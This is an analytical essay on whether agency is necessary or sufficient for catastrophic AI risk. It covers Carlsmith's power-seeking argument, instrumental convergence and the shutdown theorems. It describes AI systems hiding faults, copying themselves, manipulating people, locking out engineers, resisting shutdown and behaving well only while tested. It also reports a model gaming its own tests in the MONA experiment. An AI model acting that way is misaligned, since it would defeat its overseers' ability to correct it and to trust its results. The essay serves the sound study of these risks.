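# Is agency necessary or sufficient for catastrophic AI risk?

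## What does it mean to say that agency makes AI dangerous?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that selects and carries out actions, over one or more steps, in pursuit of a goal. Much of the writing on catastrophic AI risk relies on this concept, and two claims recur in it. The first is that an AI system is dangerous because it is an agent, and the second is that a system that is not an agent is therefore safe. People who accept one claim often accept both, but either could be true while the other is false.

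AI companies now sell agents that write software and operate computers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, lists agents as one of several types of general-purpose AI. Some researchers propose building very advanced AI that is not an agent. Whether this would remove the danger depends on what "agent" means and on how strong a link one claims between agency and danger.

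### The basic terms

A thermostat is about the simplest device that fits the definition of an agent. It measures the temperature and switches the heating on or off to keep a room near the setting its owner chose. The definition does not require consciousness, desire or understanding.

Goal-directedness is the degree to which a system's behaviour steers toward an outcome and adjusts when obstacles appear. A chess engine is quite goal-directed, at least on the board. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use chess to define agency by behaviour alone. The program qualifies because it moves reliably toward checkmate whatever its opponent plays, whether or not it "wants" to win. A thermostat is much less goal-directed, because all it can do when someone opens a window is run the heating for longer.

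A tool returns a result to a person or program, which then decides what to do with it. A route planner finds the fastest way home, and the driver chooses whether to follow it. A tool may still optimise, as the planner does when it searches many possible routes for the best one. A predictor, such as a weather model, outputs an estimate of what is or will be the case rather than a choice of action. These categories describe roles more than kinds of machine. The same chess engine can work as a tool when it shows a student its best move, or play the games itself when it is connected to an online account.

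Capability is how well a system performs tasks, whether or not it pursues goals. The weather model has a lot of it in one domain and the thermostat has almost none anywhere, though only the thermostat is an agent. Affordances are the actions and resources open to a system in use. A coding agent, which writes and tests software for its user, typically has permission to edit files and run commands, and perhaps to reach the internet; without those permissions the same underlying model can only make suggestions. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give as their extreme case a person with locked-in syndrome, who has no affordances however intelligent they may be. (Strictly, many such patients communicate by moving their eyes, which is an affordance, and a considerable one if somebody is watching. The paper makes the parallel point about an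 AI system confined to an isolated computer: it can still affect the world through the people who talk to it.)

Agency comes in degrees. Bengio and colleagues treat it as depending on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and a system can have more or less of each. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) measures it by a system's ability to take goal-directed actions, model their outcomes, and adapt when the relation between action and outcome changes. A thermostat would score low because it has no model to revise. If someone wired it to the air conditioning by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room indefinitely.

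In *AI Systems of Concern*, Matteucci, Avin and colleagues (2023) rated existing systems on "Property X", a cluster of characteristics that includes agent-like behaviour, long-range planning and strategic awareness, meaning a model of the world accurate enough to predict the effects of gaining or losing power. They rated a simulated worm low, the Diplomacy-playing program CICERO medium, and Gato, a single model that works across many domains, high. These ratings are their judgements rather than measurements, and they are dated. ChatGPT was rated "low/medium" in 2023, partly because it lacked agency, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes a product named ChatGPT Agent among its examples of agents.

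### A model is not yet a system

That change in ChatGPT involved more than a change in the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) distinguishes an AI model, a program that processes inputs and generates outputs, from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components into something people can use. Those components may include a scaffold, which is ordinary software that calls the model repeatedly and gives it memory, tools or a way to act in a loop.

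In a typical coding agent, a program called the scaffold sends the model a text containing the task, and the model returns a continuation, which may include a command such as "run the tests". The scaffold runs that command, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again, repeating this loop until the tests pass or somebody stops it. In each call the model only turns one text into another, while the loop as a whole carries out actions and responds to their results.

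So a claim about a component may not hold for the whole system. A language model that has only learned to imitate human text is not goal-directed, according to Bengio and colleagues, but a scaffold can make it act in a goal-directed way by writing the goal into its input at every step. (Developers usually also train some goal-directedness into the model itself.) Bengio and colleagues concede that the non-agentic AI they propose could be used in a similar way, if a user kept asking it what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carried out the answer, and fed back what happened. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* makes the more general claim that a system can be highly agentic because of how its parts interact, even where each part is much simpler.

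The opposite error is also possible. If a programmer must approve every change a coding agent makes, the agent and programmer together are closer to a tool, as long as the programmer actually reads the changes. The system therefore includes people, who have goals of their own. This creates a problem for the claim that catastrophe requires an agent. A terrorist using a non-agentic AI is an agent, and if the terrorist counts, the claim is true of every misuse of anything. To be worth arguing about, the claim has to concern the agency of the AI system, not that of the person using it.

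### What counts as a catastrophe, and how AI could lead to one

Grey and Segerie call a risk catastrophic when it affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery, and existential when humanity could never recover its full potential. Many writers use "catastrophic" for both, which is convenient when the question is about causes. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide the extreme end into human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive, perhaps comfortably, but lose all meaningful influence over the long-term future. They warn that showing AI could cause severe disruption falls well short of showing it could cause any of these outcomes. A catastrophe also need not be sudden. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts the usual "decisive" picture, a single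 overwhelming event, with an "accumulative" one.

Three routes to catastrophe need separating, because agency plays a different part in each.

- **Unintended goals.** An AI system pursues a goal that nobody meant it to have, or pursues an intended one by means that nobody would have approved, and people cannot stop it in time. This is the route that most arguments about agency have in view.
- **Misuse.** A person intends harm and uses an AI system to cause it. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it.
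- **Structural harm.** Systems and institutions interact in a harmful way although no operator intends it and no system malfunctions.

The division comes from Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), who objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that analysts were sorting every risk into accident or misuse. Both categories consider only the last step in a causal chain, the engineer's mistake or the user's malice. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent but contested reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilise, and so helped cause a war that few of them wanted, even though the trains ran as intended.

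Real cases mix the routes. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The death seems to have been partly an accident and partly a structural harm.

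"Accident" in the older scheme also covers more than unintended goals. A medical program that misreads a scan has malfunctioned without pursuing a goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accordingly treats ordinary unreliability separately from loss of control. An isolated error is unlikely to become a catastrophe, but it could if a great many institutions relied on the same faulty program, in which case the problem would be largely structural.

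### Necessary, sufficient, and how strongly

A condition is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome always occurs when the condition is met, and necessary if the outcome never occurs without it. Rain is sufficient for a wet lawn but not necessary, since a sprinkler would also wet it. Oxygen is necessary for an ordinary fire but not sufficient, since a fire also needs fuel and heat. The argument "it is an agent, so it is dangerous" treats agency as sufficient for danger, while "it is not an agent, so it is safe" treats agency as necessary. A harmless agent would be a counterexample only to the claim that agency is sufficient, and a dangerous non-agent only to the claim that it is necessary.

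Few people who make either inference mean it as strictly as a logician would. Each comes in at least three strengths.

| Strength | Sufficiency: agents are dangerous | Necessity: non-agents are safe |
|---|---|---|
| Without exception | Every AI agent carries a serious risk of catastrophe. | No AI system that is not an agent carries such a risk. |
| By default | An AI agent carries such a risk unless somebody takes particular steps to prevent it. | A non-agent carries no such risk unless somebody does something out of the ordinary with it. |
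| As a rise in probability | Other things equal, more agency means a higher chance of catastrophe. | Other things equal, less agency means a lower chance of catastrophe. |

One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that allows no exceptions. The claim that agency is always sufficient for catastrophic risk is false because a thermostat is an agent and is harmless. Refuting the claim that agency is always necessary would take one non-agentic system with a serious chance of leading to catastrophe. A system is harmless in this sense if it carries little risk, and the fact that it has not yet caused a catastrophe is weak evidence of that, because such an event would happen at most once. A convincing example of a harmless agent therefore includes a reason why it could not do great harm. A thermostat could not because it can only switch the heating on and off.

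Default claims allow exceptions, as "birds fly" allows for penguins, but a broad class of counterexamples, built and used in the ordinary way, counts against them. Harmless agents such as thermostats and chess programs are common, so the claim that agents in general are dangerous by default is hard to defend, and its defenders do better to restrict it to highly capable agents. Default claims also depend on what counts as ordinary use. If language models are now routinely connected to scaffolds, then the argument that a model is safe "as long as nobody connects it to a scaffold" no longer describes the default.

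The claim that agency makes catastrophe more likely is harder to refute and easier to accept. Smoking is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer, but it raises the risk, and one smoker who stays healthy doesn't disprove that. Evidence against the claim about agency would have to come from comparing similar systems, ideally the same model with and without the action loop, given the same information and the same users, and finding that the agentic version was no more likely to contribute to a catastrophe. Comparing today's coding agents with today's weather models would not test the claim, because they differ in far more than agency.

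At this strength the two inferences also become one. Write *C* for catastrophe and *K* for everything held fixed, such as capability and the setting of use. The sufficiency claim then comes to

P(*C* | agent, *K*) > P(*C* | non-agent, *K*),

and the necessity claim is the same inequality read from right to left. It leaves open how large either number is. Suppose, with invented figures, that some powerful system would carry a 5% chance of catastrophe as an agent and 1% as a non-agent. Removing its agency would have been well worth doing, and it would be absurd to call what remained safe. Much of the confusion in this area probably comes from moving between "safer" and "safe" without noticing.

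### Who comes near to holding them

Published statements of either inference at full strength are hard to find. Matteucci and colleagues come close to claiming sufficiency when they call the characteristics in Property X "intrinsically dangerous", but the same sentence adds that safety and control become difficult to guarantee when those characteristics combine with greater capabilities. They compare this to power generation, which harms the climate only if total output is high and enough of it comes from high-carbon sources. Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the best-known argument that agents would seek power, likewise concerns only systems that have advanced capabilities and make plans with strategic awareness. Grey and Segerie deny the strong claim outright ("Agency itself isn't inherently risky") and attribute the danger to the combination of goal-directed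 behaviour with other capabilities, such as deception. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes only the claim about probability, that agents pose "heightened risks" because they act autonomously, which leaves people less chance to step in before a failure does harm.

Those who propose building non-agentic AI take the view that agency is necessary for catastrophic risk. An early example is Holden Karnofsky's 2012 proposal that developers make advanced AI a tool, and Bengio and colleagues have developed the fullest recent one. They describe their non-agentic system as "safe by design" and argue that an AI needs intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness together to pose the dangers they discuss, so removing any one would deal with most kinds of loss-of-control risk. Because they also warn about powerful agents, they come closer than anyone else discussed here to holding that agency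 is both necessary and sufficient. But their safety claim doesn't cover every loss-of-control risk, and it doesn't cover misuse. They say that a malicious user could employ their system to design a biological weapon or produce propaganda, and that technical measures alone would not prevent this.

Claims that agency makes AI dangerous also differ in whether they treat capability as part of agency. Bengio and colleagues count intelligence as part of agency, so a thermostat is barely an agent in their sense, and "powerful agents are dangerous" already includes a condition about capability. If agency means only choosing and carrying out actions toward a goal, that condition has to be stated separately, and agency is only one part of what makes a system dangerous. Adding the condition helps less with the claim that agency is necessary for catastrophe. A weather model and a route planner may be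 safe because they are not agents, or because they lack the capability to cause a catastrophe, whoever uses them. Distinguishing these explanations would require a highly capable non-agent. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy among the conditions for an AI system to cause catastrophe on its own, but they do not extend the requirement to human misuse, which they think can cause severe harm through systems with little autonomy.

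## Why do many researchers locate the danger in agents?

Many researchers single out agents mainly because a capable one might work against the people trying to correct it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, draws a contrast with a nuclear meltdown, where the contamination is hard to clean up but doesn't plan to avoid the clean-up crew. He uses it to explain why he considers power-seeking the most salient route from unintended AI behaviour to existential catastrophe. A faulty AI system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing position allows, and it will not resist being shut down, so people would probably notice and contain the fault in time. A system that plans better than its overseers might instead hide the fault, copy itself to other computers or manipulate people into protecting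 it.

In one of Carlsmith's examples, an AI system runs the electrical grid for two towns, and a flaw in its objective makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but the harm goes no further. The harm could spread further if the system broke into outside computers to improve its calculations, or locked out engineers trying to take back control.

Some writers reach a similar worry by comparing species. They argue that people control the fate of chimpanzees because people are more intelligent, so people should hesitate before building something more intelligent than themselves. Carlsmith finds the comparison suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. More importantly, chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas AI developers can shape what they build.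 Carlsmith therefore sets out a more specific argument with six premises.

### Six premises and a probability

The argument concerns AI systems that have advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. A system has advanced capability if it outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking, military strategy or persuasion. It engages in agentic planning if it uses a model of the world to make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. Carlsmith considers this much the same as agency, with the emphasis on planning. His definition covers the Go-playing program AlphaGo but not thermostats. His rough test for strategic awareness is whether the system could use its model to answer questions such as "what would happen if I tried to stop people from turning me off?" about as well as a person could. AlphaGo would fail because it models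 only the game of Go.

A system that can only answer questions could still be an agentic planner in this sense, and so could a group of programs that don't plan individually. Writing a business plan on request doesn't make a language model an agentic planner, because the model may not be choosing its output to advance any objective of its own.

Carlsmith's report calls a system with all three properties an APS system (advanced, planning, strategically aware). In April 2021 he estimated the probability of each of six claims about such systems, assuming the earlier claims were true.

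| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability, given the claims above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems. | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy. | 40% | 21% |
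| Some deployed APS systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | 5% |

The first figure is a forecast of AI progress, and Carlsmith invites readers to substitute their own. He argues that the incentives are strong because many of the jobs people want AI to do seem to require planning. Developers might also find that the cheapest way to train a capable system produces a planner, or planning might emerge as systems grow more sophisticated, whether or not anyone wanted it. His main doubt was that collections of specialised programs might do the work instead. In 2021 he judged that existing AI systems lacked planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell agents, so the planning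 part of this premise looks stronger than it did.

Most of the technical argument concerns the third claim. Developers usually shape a modern AI system by rewarding behaviour, and the reward may be a poor stand-in for what they want. A program that earned reward for hitting green blocks along a boat race course learned to drive in circles, hitting the same blocks over and over. Even with a perfect reward, a system might learn the wrong objective. If a green arrow marks the exit of every maze in training, a system rewarded for reaching exits could learn to look for green arrows instead, and would go to the arrow if somebody moved it away from the exit.

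Carlsmith nevertheless gave this claim only a 40% probability. Developers need a system to avoid seeking power only in the situations it actually meets, which is a much lower bar than avoiding it in every possible situation. They can train against the power-seeking they observe, and testing should expose many faults before release. These safeguards would work less well against a system that behaved well during testing in order to be deployed. Carlsmith thought this possible, but noted that it requires a particular pattern of incentives and that developers would be looking for it.

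If unsafe systems are tempting to use, somebody will probably use them, since some developers are less careful than others and competition pushes the rest to follow. But a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humans losing control. Smaller failures would probably come first, and governments could respond with new laws or bans. The main reason the fifth figure is as low as 40% is that people could correct course in this way.

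Multiplying the six figures gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all the premises, and he reports that the result ranges from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%, in a note that does not break the increase down by premise. Rohin Shah, writing in the Alignment Newsletter, got 3% with his own inputs and then revised this to about 4%. He was somewhat more optimistic than Carlsmith about remedies. Because these estimates are so unstable, they are useful mainly for showing where people disagree.

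Carlsmith's essay *Existential risk from power-seeking AI*, published in the 2025 volume *Essays on Longtermism*, keeps the same six premises at less than half the length. Carlsmith (2023) had already posted a version in March of that year, titled *Shorter version of report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, so the essay probably does not reassess the risk in light of the agents that companies had begun to sell by 2025.

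### Why would an agent seek power?

The link between planning and power-seeking comes from instrumental convergence, an idea that Stephen Omohundro put forward in 2008 and Nick Bostrom developed in 2012. An agent pursues final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals as means to something else. The claim is that some instrumental goals are useful for many different final goals in many situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Their examples include self-preservation, acquiring resources, improving one's own abilities and technology, and keeping one's final goals unchanged.

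A robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to protect itself, because it will fail if somebody destroys it on the way. A system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible will make fewer if somebody reverses that goal, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out that Omohundro and Bostrom say little explicitly about power in their papers, but that many if not all of their examples are forms of it. An agent that doesn't value power for its own sake still has a reason to seek it if power would help it achieve its goal within the time it plans for.

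Carlsmith argues that if an APS system makes strategic plans in pursuit of a flawed objective, people should expect it by default to seek power in ways they did not intend. He regards this as an empirical generalisation that could have exceptions. For example, training might produce a system that pursues a flawed objective but never considers plans that involve gaining power. He suspects that this would be tricky to arrange, because the system could see that power would help and would have to disregard this every time.

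Agents can learn that resources are useful without being rewarded for acquiring them. In a small example, OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward for staying out of sight and the seekers for seeing them. Neither team earned reward for handling the objects, but both learned to take control of them, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. The experiment is not evidence that such behaviour is hard to prevent, since the experimenters do not seem to have been trying to prevent it.

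Most people plan strategically, but very few try to take over the world. Carlsmith's report answers this objection by attributing people's restraint largely to their circumstances. They face others who are about as capable as they are, and they are also held back by laws, conscience and the effort involved. Very few people devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque. The worry is that a highly capable AI system would have many more opportunities to gain a lot with little effort.

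The argument relies on the usefulness of power, not on any resemblance between AI and people. It is therefore not refuted by another objection, that evolution made people hungry for power and AI systems will not share that history. But this objection suggests a better one, which is that developers can try to build AI systems that leave power alone, while no such effort shaped human evolution.

### A mathematical version

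In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove that power is useful for most goals. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) gives a simplified account of their model, then criticises it.

In the model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and each state *s* gives it a reward *R*(*s*). A complete list of rewards represents the agent's goal. Later rewards count for less: a reward that arrives *t* steps from now counts only γᵗ times its face value, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. Let *V*(*s*) be the discounted total that the agent would collect from *s* onwards if it made the best possible choices. Somebody who does not know the agent's goal can average over the goals it might have, and this gives the definition of power:

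Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

E is the average over possible rewards. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can no longer affect the reward for the state it is already in, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Power in this sense is roughly how well an agent could do from a given position, averaged over the goals it might have.

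For example, imagine an agent at a junction. A corridor on the left leads to one room, and a hall on the right has three exits, each leading to a different room. Once the agent enters a room, it stays there and collects that room's reward at every step. The corridor and the hall give no reward. Each room's reward is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, independently of the others.

From the corridor, the agent's future rewards add up to *r*γ/(1 − γ), where *r* is the reward of the single room. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves *r*, which averages 1/2. From the hall, the agent can pick the best of three rooms, and the largest of three such random numbers averages 3/4. The hall therefore has more power than the corridor.

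The same example shows how an agent can favour power without having it as a goal. Four different rewards can be assigned to the four rooms in 24 ways. In 18 of them, the room with the highest reward is behind the hall, so an agent that maximises its reward goes right. In the other 6, it goes left. If the single room on the left represents being switched off, three-quarters of these goals give the agent a reason to avoid that, although none of them is about survival.

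Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. Suppose the futures open to an agent after action A include a relabelled copy of those open to it after action B. Then, roughly, at least as many rearrangements of any set of rewards favour A, the action with more options, as favour B. They inferred that agents which choose optimally would tend to resist deactivation. They also conjectured that agents which care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents.

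### When can options be ranked by power?

The hall and the corridor are easy to compare because the hall offers three of the same thing and the corridor only one. In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney examined how much of the argument still holds in such cases. He was responding partly to Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), which raised five challenges to results like Turner's.

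Tarsney measures an agent's position by the set of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns probabilities to final outcomes. He assumes that the agent's goal is random, with no outcome favoured in advance, and that the agent always maximises expected utility. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position also offers an improvement in every direction, as extra money or computing power roughly might, the agent chooses it with probability 1, and would accept some risk of a bad outcome to get there. When the comparison requires relabelling the outcomes, as with the corridor and the hall, the basic result is only that the agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one.

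Other pairs of options have no ranking at all, because which option is more useful depends on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out one outcome of its choice and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that would be content with anything except one dreadful outcome should take the first option and rule that outcome out, which makes a good result certain; under the second, the probability of a good result would be only 5/6. An agent that cares about only one outcome should take the second option, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Tarsney proves that no ranking of every pair of options by power can also predict, for every such pair, which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose.

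The difficulty largely disappears for an agent that could gain nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because such power would satisfy almost any goal. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more useful for predicting the behaviour of agents with a good chance at such power than that of agents that face many strong competitors, where seeking power has serious downsides and often fails. So even the most general form of the argument depends heavily on capability and circumstances, and knowing only that a system is an agent gives little basis for predicting what it will do.

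Dmitri Gallow is more sceptical. Tarsney and Thorstad report that in *Instrumental divergence* he accepts that some goals are convergent but denies that power-seeking is one of them. He warns that the thesis can be made true by definition. If power just means the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrifice, it is obviously useful, but nothing interesting follows. Tarsney admits that his own results are mathematically elementary, but replies that they still show that an agent may give something up to gain power, and that goals such as survival and gathering information are special cases of seeking it.

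Gallow also argues, according to Thorstad, that disempowering people might reduce an AI system's options rather than expand them, because it could leave fewer agents to interact with. This seems to give a system that depends on people a good reason not to disempower them, but it is less reassuring about a system that could replace whatever people provide.

An agent can also gain power without taking it from anyone else. If several friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily accept any topping the others suggested, then in Tarsney's sense each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and will not defer to one another. The argument therefore depends on a conflict between what the AI system pursues and what people will accept, and the mathematics of options does not establish that conflict.

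### From useful to pursued

Thorstad objects that Bostrom's account conflates the claim that power would help an agent achieve its goal with the claim that the agent will pursue power. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires the even stronger claim that agents are likely to pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Most people pursue money, but very few rob banks, and hardly any seek total control over the world, which most would not much enjoy having.

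A flawed objective does not necessarily close this gap. An AI system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would not threaten anybody. To be dangerous, it would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered people, or care so much about something else that it would disempower them to achieve it. Thorstad finds no existing example of an error on that scale. The standard cases come from simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests as intended. He thinks a system with a broad understanding of language and morality is much less likely to go wrong in this way. As an illustration, he asked GPT-4o, a language model, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

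This last piece of evidence is weak. Carlsmith had already pointed out that understanding what people want is part of being capable, and that the hard part is getting a system to pursue it. A model's answer to a question about an outrageous plan is mostly evidence that it understands what people want. The actions of agents given real tools and narrow tasks in 2026 are better evidence of what they pursue.

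Thorstad's criticism of the theorems is more damaging. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. In the example of the corridor and the hall, suppose the corridor led to ten rooms for counting sheep, with rewards drawn in the same way as before. The corridor would then lead to the best of the thirteen rooms 10 times out of 13, so most goals would favour it. Defenders of the theorems could accept this, but then developers could apparently remove the danger by adding more harmless states. Defenders could instead reply that a sensible agent would regard all sheep-counting as much the same. That is surely right, but it means that the number of states was never a reliable guide to what an agent would do.

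Counting goals also differs from estimating how likely they are. If Thorstad can either help an old lady across the road or rob, blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime. But he is not law-abiding by luck, because his upbringing did not pick his values at random. AI training does not pick goals at random either. A theorem about most possible goals therefore supports a forecast only if someone can show that training leaves the relevant part of a system's goals close to arbitrary, or pushes it in a bad direction. The boat race and the maze are attempts to show the latter. The theorems add little to the informal argument, because they make precise the sense in which power is useful, which few people doubted, but do not settle the dispute about training.

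Carlsmith could make two good replies. First, Thorstad disputes the claim that "a wide range of intelligent agents" would pursue power to a catastrophic degree, but a weaker claim is enough for Carlsmith's conclusion. His fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power, and his fifth adds their effects together, so no single system has to aim at controlling the world. Second, the bank example is less reassuring than it looks, because it depends on Thorstad having other values strong enough to make him leave the bank alone. Carlsmith's third premise concerns the open question of whether developers can reliably give an AI system values like that and check that they have done so before deploying it.

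Tarsney observes that a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about. Showing that power-seeking is not inevitable therefore doesn't show that it is unlikely enough to ignore. Thorstad's objections are best read as reasons to lower the probabilities in the third, fourth and fifth premises, perhaps by a lot.

### How much of this depends on agency?

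The argument depends on planning, because planning is how a system would get from finding power useful to trying to gain it. Without planning, there would be less reason to expect a faulty system to resist correction. But the argument also assumes that the system has advanced capability, strategic awareness and a flawed objective, that someone decides to deploy it, and that everyone else fails to contain it. The argument does not apply to an agent that lacks any of the first three, however persistently it pursues its goal. For example, it does not apply to AlphaGo, and still would not if AlphaGo became a thousand times better at Go.

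Carlsmith's 2021 figures imply that even the combination of agency, capability and strategic awareness is not sufficient for catastrophe. If his first two premises are true, so that APS systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them, the probabilities of the remaining four multiply to about 10%. That leaves roughly a 90% chance of avoiding this kind of catastrophe until 2070. His later estimate would make the 10% figure higher, though the note does not give enough detail to say by how much.

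## Which agents pose little threat, and what keeps them that way?

An agent may pose little threat because it lacks the means to do great harm, or because it has no reason to. Thermostats and Go programs lack the means. Researchers have tried to design capable agents that would have little reason to gain power or resist correction, for example because they ignore the distant future or have no preference about how long they keep running. If such designs worked, they would show that an agent can be both capable and safe. They would not refute the claim that capable agents are dangerous by default, since that claim is about agents built without such precautions.

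### Narrow ability and few affordances

AlphaGo is a strong agent, but every action open to it is a move in a game of Go. No series of moves can copy the program to another computer or lock anyone out of a building. Connecting it to a bank account would not make it dangerous, because it models only Go. It lacks both dangerous affordances and the ability to use them, so if its owner were wrong about one, the other would still limit the harm.

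Developers can restrict the actions of more general agents too. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) describe an agent that manages a data centre's workload and chooses freely within a safe range of settings. Another agent might use a computer but be unable to delete files completely. The researchers think such restrictions suit environments where people know which actions are risky and where there are few ways to bring about a given result. An ordinary computer offers many ways to get the same result. For example, an agent without permission to delete a file could overwrite it with blanks or write a program that deletes it.

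Removing a restriction on a general agent is also easier than teaching AlphaGo anything besides Go. The owner of a coding agent can give it internet access by changing a setting, and often has good reason to. *The Shutdown Problem*, a 2024 post by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, argues that it would be difficult to ensure that agents never have the means to resist being switched off, because people would have to forgo the large benefits of giving them web browsers, robot limbs and an understanding of the world. He concludes that developers should work on agents' motives instead.

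### Short horizons

An agent that cares little about the future has little use for power that it would gain only later. Suppose an agent earns 1 unit of reward per step for doing its job. It could instead spend *k* steps gaining power, earning nothing in the meantime, and then earn *m* units per step for ever. With a discount factor of γ, its job is worth 1/(1 − γ) and the alternative is worth γᵏ*m*/(1 − γ). Gaining power therefore pays only if

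γᵏ × *m* > 1.

If power multiplies the reward by 10 and takes 20 steps to gain, γ must exceed about 0.89. If it takes one step, γ need only exceed 0.1. The table gives thresholds for other cases.

| Power multiplies reward by | Gained in 1 step | Gained in 20 steps | Gained in 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.50 | 0.87 |

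Myopia therefore protects people only when power is slow to gain. A discount factor of 0.99, a common choice in reinforcement learning, exceeds every threshold in the table. A better hacker or negotiator needs fewer steps to gain power, so a discount factor that kept one agent harmless might not keep a more capable successor harmless. The calculation also assumes that the agent gives up its ordinary reward while it gains power. If it could gain power while doing its job as usual, seeking power would be worthwhile at any discount factor above zero.

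The theorems about power-seeking mostly concern patient agents. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that Turner and colleagues' explanation of why agents tend to avoid shutdown uses a result without discounting. He also describes a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, in which an agent can either shut down or move on to unfamiliar states, including one that it can keep returning to. For any set of rewards that makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for that other state means shutdown is no longer best, provided the discount factor γ is high enough, which means the agent is patient enough. If γ is low, shutdown may still be best, because the other state could be too many steps away to matter. Neither result gives much reason to expect a very impatient agent to resist shutdown.

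Developers can also shorten an agent's horizon with a deadline. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) lists a suggestion by David Dalrymple that developers give agents goals with a time limit, so that after a certain period the agent prefers to shut down. A robot that cares only about delivering coffee before noon has no reason to object to being switched off at one o'clock, though it still has a reason to object at half past eleven.

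### Training that ignores later rewards

Developers can shape a trained agent's goals only indirectly, through rewards, so they can't simply write in a low γ as they would in an equation. Farquhar and colleagues tested a way to make the training itself short-sighted, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). It is meant to stop agents from learning multi-step plans that earn high reward but that the designers would reject if they understood them.

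In ordinary reinforcement learning, training strengthens an action according to the reward it earns now plus the reward that follows later. Under MONA, an action *a* in situation *s* earns only

*r*(*s*, *a*) + *A*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the immediate reward and *A* is how useful an overseer expects the action to prove later. The overseer has to make this judgement without seeing what the action leads to. The method amounts to setting γ to 0 and replacing the agent's foresight with the overseer's.

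The researchers compared the two kinds of training in three environments, giving both the same feedback. In one, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash read a programming problem, wrote tests for a solution, and then wrote code to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for whether they covered the whole problem. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, then bad code that passed them. The model trained with MONA earned less reward, but its code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

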